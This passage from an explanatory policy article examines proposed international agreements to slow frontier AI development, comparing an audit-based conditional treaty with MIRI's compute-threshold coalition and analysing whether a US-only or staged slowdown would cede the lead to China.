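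Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the current relationship may not allow much more than the September results. MacCarthy and Schonander also favour modest aims, with a dialogue limited to technical risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI and no negotiation of an arms-control deal. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which makes a treaty on the pace of AI development unlikely while he is president.

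### Two treaties with different entry conditions

Researchers have nevertheless drafted treaties for a time when governments are more willing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. If a developer trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

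Audit findings could therefore force a developer to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. The amount of computing power determines only who must be audited. This makes the treaty less restrictive than a ban, but its pauses depend on tests that the paper itself describes as immature. The network might act too late if it paused only models proven to be dangerous, but pausing every doubtful model would come close to a ban.

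Countries with safety institutes would have to join early, since the institutes' staff would run the system. Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so a network based on that list would have started without China. The network could not pause a developer in a country outside the treaty. Incentives to join, one of the supporting processes the paper reviews, would have to bring those countries in.

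*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's governing council. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, potentially for decades.

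Inside the coalition, a developer's duties would depend on how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model:

- Below 10^22, it would need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^24, it could not train the model at all.

DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, so the ban would have covered some models that already existed. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. A low threshold covers many developers who are far from the frontier, while a high one may miss dangerous models.

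The MIRI draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The limit is low so that a hidden cluster of that size could not quickly train a prohibited model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, which could break the rule on approval, but about five years to reach 10^24. Better training methods would weaken this protection, so the draft also restricts some research.

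### How the MIRI draft treats countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. In a LessWrong post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the coalition would try to prevent this by cutting non-members off from advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by banning imports of non-members' AI services. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would receive technical help.

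The chip controls depend on a few suppliers. American companies design most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore be pivotal to the agreement without having a frontier developer. If they refused to join, non-parties could have a way to train models that the coalition had banned.

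A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A country that left the coalition would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face these measures afterwards.

This goes much further than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, and could start a war if the target was a nuclear power. The post cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced severe sanctions, as an example of how to deal with such a country. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, so sanctions can punish a country without stopping it. Punishment afterwards would be useless if, as MIRI thinks, the technology could kill everyone the first time it fails.

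The coalition would also be hard to start. The MIRI team expects monitoring to be most expensive early on, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work, so small countries would have a reason to wait. The team proposes that large economies join first and pay for most of the monitoring, which again puts the United States and China at the centre.

### Whether a US-only agreement hands China the lead

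Many American officials fear that slowing down without China would put China ahead. Sacks makes this argument against Amodei's proposed regulator, and Bessent says American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. ChinaTalk replies that the lead is large enough for the United States to slow down somewhat and probably stay ahead.

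People disagree partly because they have different kinds of slowdown in mind. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US-only pause. That would make the pause nearly useless for their purpose, which could take decades, but six months would be enough for a three-month delay.

Suppose the American lead is L months, the total delay is D, and a share f of the delay passes on to Chinese developers because they have fewer new American models to learn from. Afterwards,

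remaining lead = L − (1 − f) × D

With a six-month lead and a three-month delay, American developers stay three months ahead if none of the delay passes on to foreign developers, and four and a half months ahead if half of it does. With a four-month lead and a six-month delay, they end up two months behind if none passes on, or one month ahead if half does.

Neither side usually spells out its other assumptions, but its conclusion depends on something like these:

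| Assumption | A US-only slowdown gives away the lead | A limited slowdown is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag | Short, or likely to shrink during the delay | Several months, and fairly stable |
| Chip controls | Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or make their own | The controls hold for at least as long as the delay |
| Chinese policy | The government uses the opening to push its companies ahead | Chinese companies cannot speed up much, even if the government wants them to |

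Bessent's remarks about chips support the other side of the argument. He said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, which would make it difficult for Chinese developers to exploit a short American delay. On 16 November, the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Governments could not rely on such controls for an agreement lasting years, because Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years.

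Chinese policy is harder to predict. McGuire thinks China is already close enough to believe that it can catch up. If a delay cut the gap from six months to three, the Chinese government might put more money into its developers, and the estimates from before the delay would no longer apply. The government might instead take the delay as a sign that the Americans were serious about safety. So the lead is probably large enough for one short, fixed delay, but it is a poor basis for an open-ended one.

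### Starting at home and tightening later

A staged agreement could use that limited time to bring China in. In the MIRI team's version, countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then develop ways to check compliance, and gradually accept firm commitments. A plan for pacing could work similarly, with a separate participation threshold for each stage.

Suppose the first stage began once all five American frontier developers were bound, and it imposed Amodei's 90-day wait. If new models doubled the speed of research, each wait would set each developer back 45 days. A government that had a six-month lead over China and wanted to keep at least three months of it could then allow two waits if they didn't delay Chinese developers at all, or four if they delayed Chinese developers by half as much as American ones.

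The second stage would begin when China had bound every Chinese developer that was within, say, nine months of the leader, and both governments could check compliance. The waits could then be longer, because they would delay both American and Chinese developers and leave the gap between them much the same. Other countries would still have to join before their developers caught up.

China might prefer to leave the agreement in its first stage, when only the Americans wait. Chinese developers would gain up to 45 days on them each time without giving up anything, and would also benefit from whatever the Americans did to make AI safer. If China joined, the Americans would slow down more, but so would Chinese companies. Joining would therefore make sense only if the Chinese government valued the extra safety more than the chance to catch up, or received something else in return.

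Better access to chips is the obvious incentive to offer, but it could help Chinese developers catch up if they later left the agreement. The US government has instead been tightening access, and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI talks entirely. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule.

American companies could also become an obstacle. If China's entry meant longer waits for them, they would have a reason to oppose the inspections needed to begin the second stage. They could do this without openly opposing the agreement, by arguing that Chinese inspectors might steal their secrets. Chinese companies could say the same about American inspectors. Each government might then refuse to let inspectors in until the other did, and the second stage would never start.

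An expiry date would keep the Americans from waiting alone indefinitely. For example, the first stage could end after two waits unless China had joined. But the Chinese government would then know exactly how long it had to hold out.
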